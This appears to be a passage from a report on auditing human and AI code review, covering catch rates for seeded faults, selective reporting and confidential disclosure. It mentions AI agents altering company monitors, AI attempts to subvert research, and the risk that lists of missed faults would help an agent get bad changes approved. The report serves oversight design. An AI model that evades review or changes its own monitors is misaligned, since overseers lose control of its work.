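| Share of changes with substantive comments | The total includes comments by AI | A sample that the auditor sorts without seeing who wrote what |
| Rejection rate | Duplicates and abandoned changes count as rejections | The reason for each rejection |
| Catch rate | The seeds are easy, or some results are missing | Every seed, plus some that the auditor wrote |
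| Defects that escaped review | Nobody looked for them | Approved changes that the auditor has experts reread |
| Time to review and fix | The clock stops when someone opens the flag | When the harmful activity ended |
| Flawed proposals overridden | The flaws are obvious | How many sound proposals people also overrode |

The auditor should also ask exactly what each test covered. In April 2026 Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the Claude Mythos Preview model. Three days later it publicly added a clarification that its red-teaming, or simulated attack, had covered one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. A reader of the first version could have thought the test showed much more than it did.

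Selective reporting is harder to detect. Suppose a company has ten teams whose reviewers all catch 60% of faults, and it tests each team with ten seeded faults. There is a 38% chance that at least one team catches nine or ten. If the company publishes only that team's result, its reviewers will look excellent. The auditor should get a list of all planned tests before testing begins and ask for the result of each one.

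Rereading approved changes can't replace seeding when serious faults are rare. If an auditor rereads 30 randomly chosen changes and finds no serious fault, the true share of faulty changes could still be almost 10%. To be 95% confident that the share was below one in 500, the auditor would need to reread about 1,500 changes and find no serious fault. That is more than six quarters of the example team's work. Rereading is still useful for finding kinds of mistakes nobody thought to plant.

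Audits should also happen on a schedule. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than assessing one model at its public release. Periodic assessment suits code review especially well because agents also change a company's monitors between releases.

### The case for confidential reporting

Full publication could do harm because a list of the faults that reviewers usually miss would help anyone trying to get a bad change approved, including an agent that could search the web. Chan and colleagues consider totals less sensitive than breakdowns that reveal particular methods of attack. They also rate retrospectives as moderately to highly sensitive because the results could expose weak oversight and raise safety concerns.

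Compulsory publication would also give companies a reason to choose easy seeds, because a poor catch rate could make headlines. Reporting the rate only to a regulator or auditor would reduce that pressure, though some would remain if a poor result could lead to restrictions. When reports are voluntary, readers have to trust the company's choice of what to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming information it could have withheld, but only on the presumption that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

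Confidentiality also has drawbacks. Customers and independent researchers can't challenge evidence they can't see, and a regulator may become too comfortable with a company it depends on for information. If the regulator received a bad result and did nothing, it would face no public pressure to explain why.

Companies could reduce those drawbacks by publishing who ran each test, how many seeds it used, how many the reviewers caught, and what share of sound changes they rejected. The auditor would receive the seeds, the reviewers' verdicts and the breakdown by type of fault. Outsiders could then calculate the uncertainty and compare results from year to year without learning which faults reviewers miss.

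Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some measures confidentially, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Their main candidates include attempts by AI systems to subvert research and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, but not their tests of oversight or their retrospectives. Both should be included because they provide the most direct evidence of whether oversight works. However, an industry average would be a poor way to report them. If four companies caught 95% of seeded defects and a fifth caught 20%, the average would be 80%, and readers would not know that one company had done so badly.
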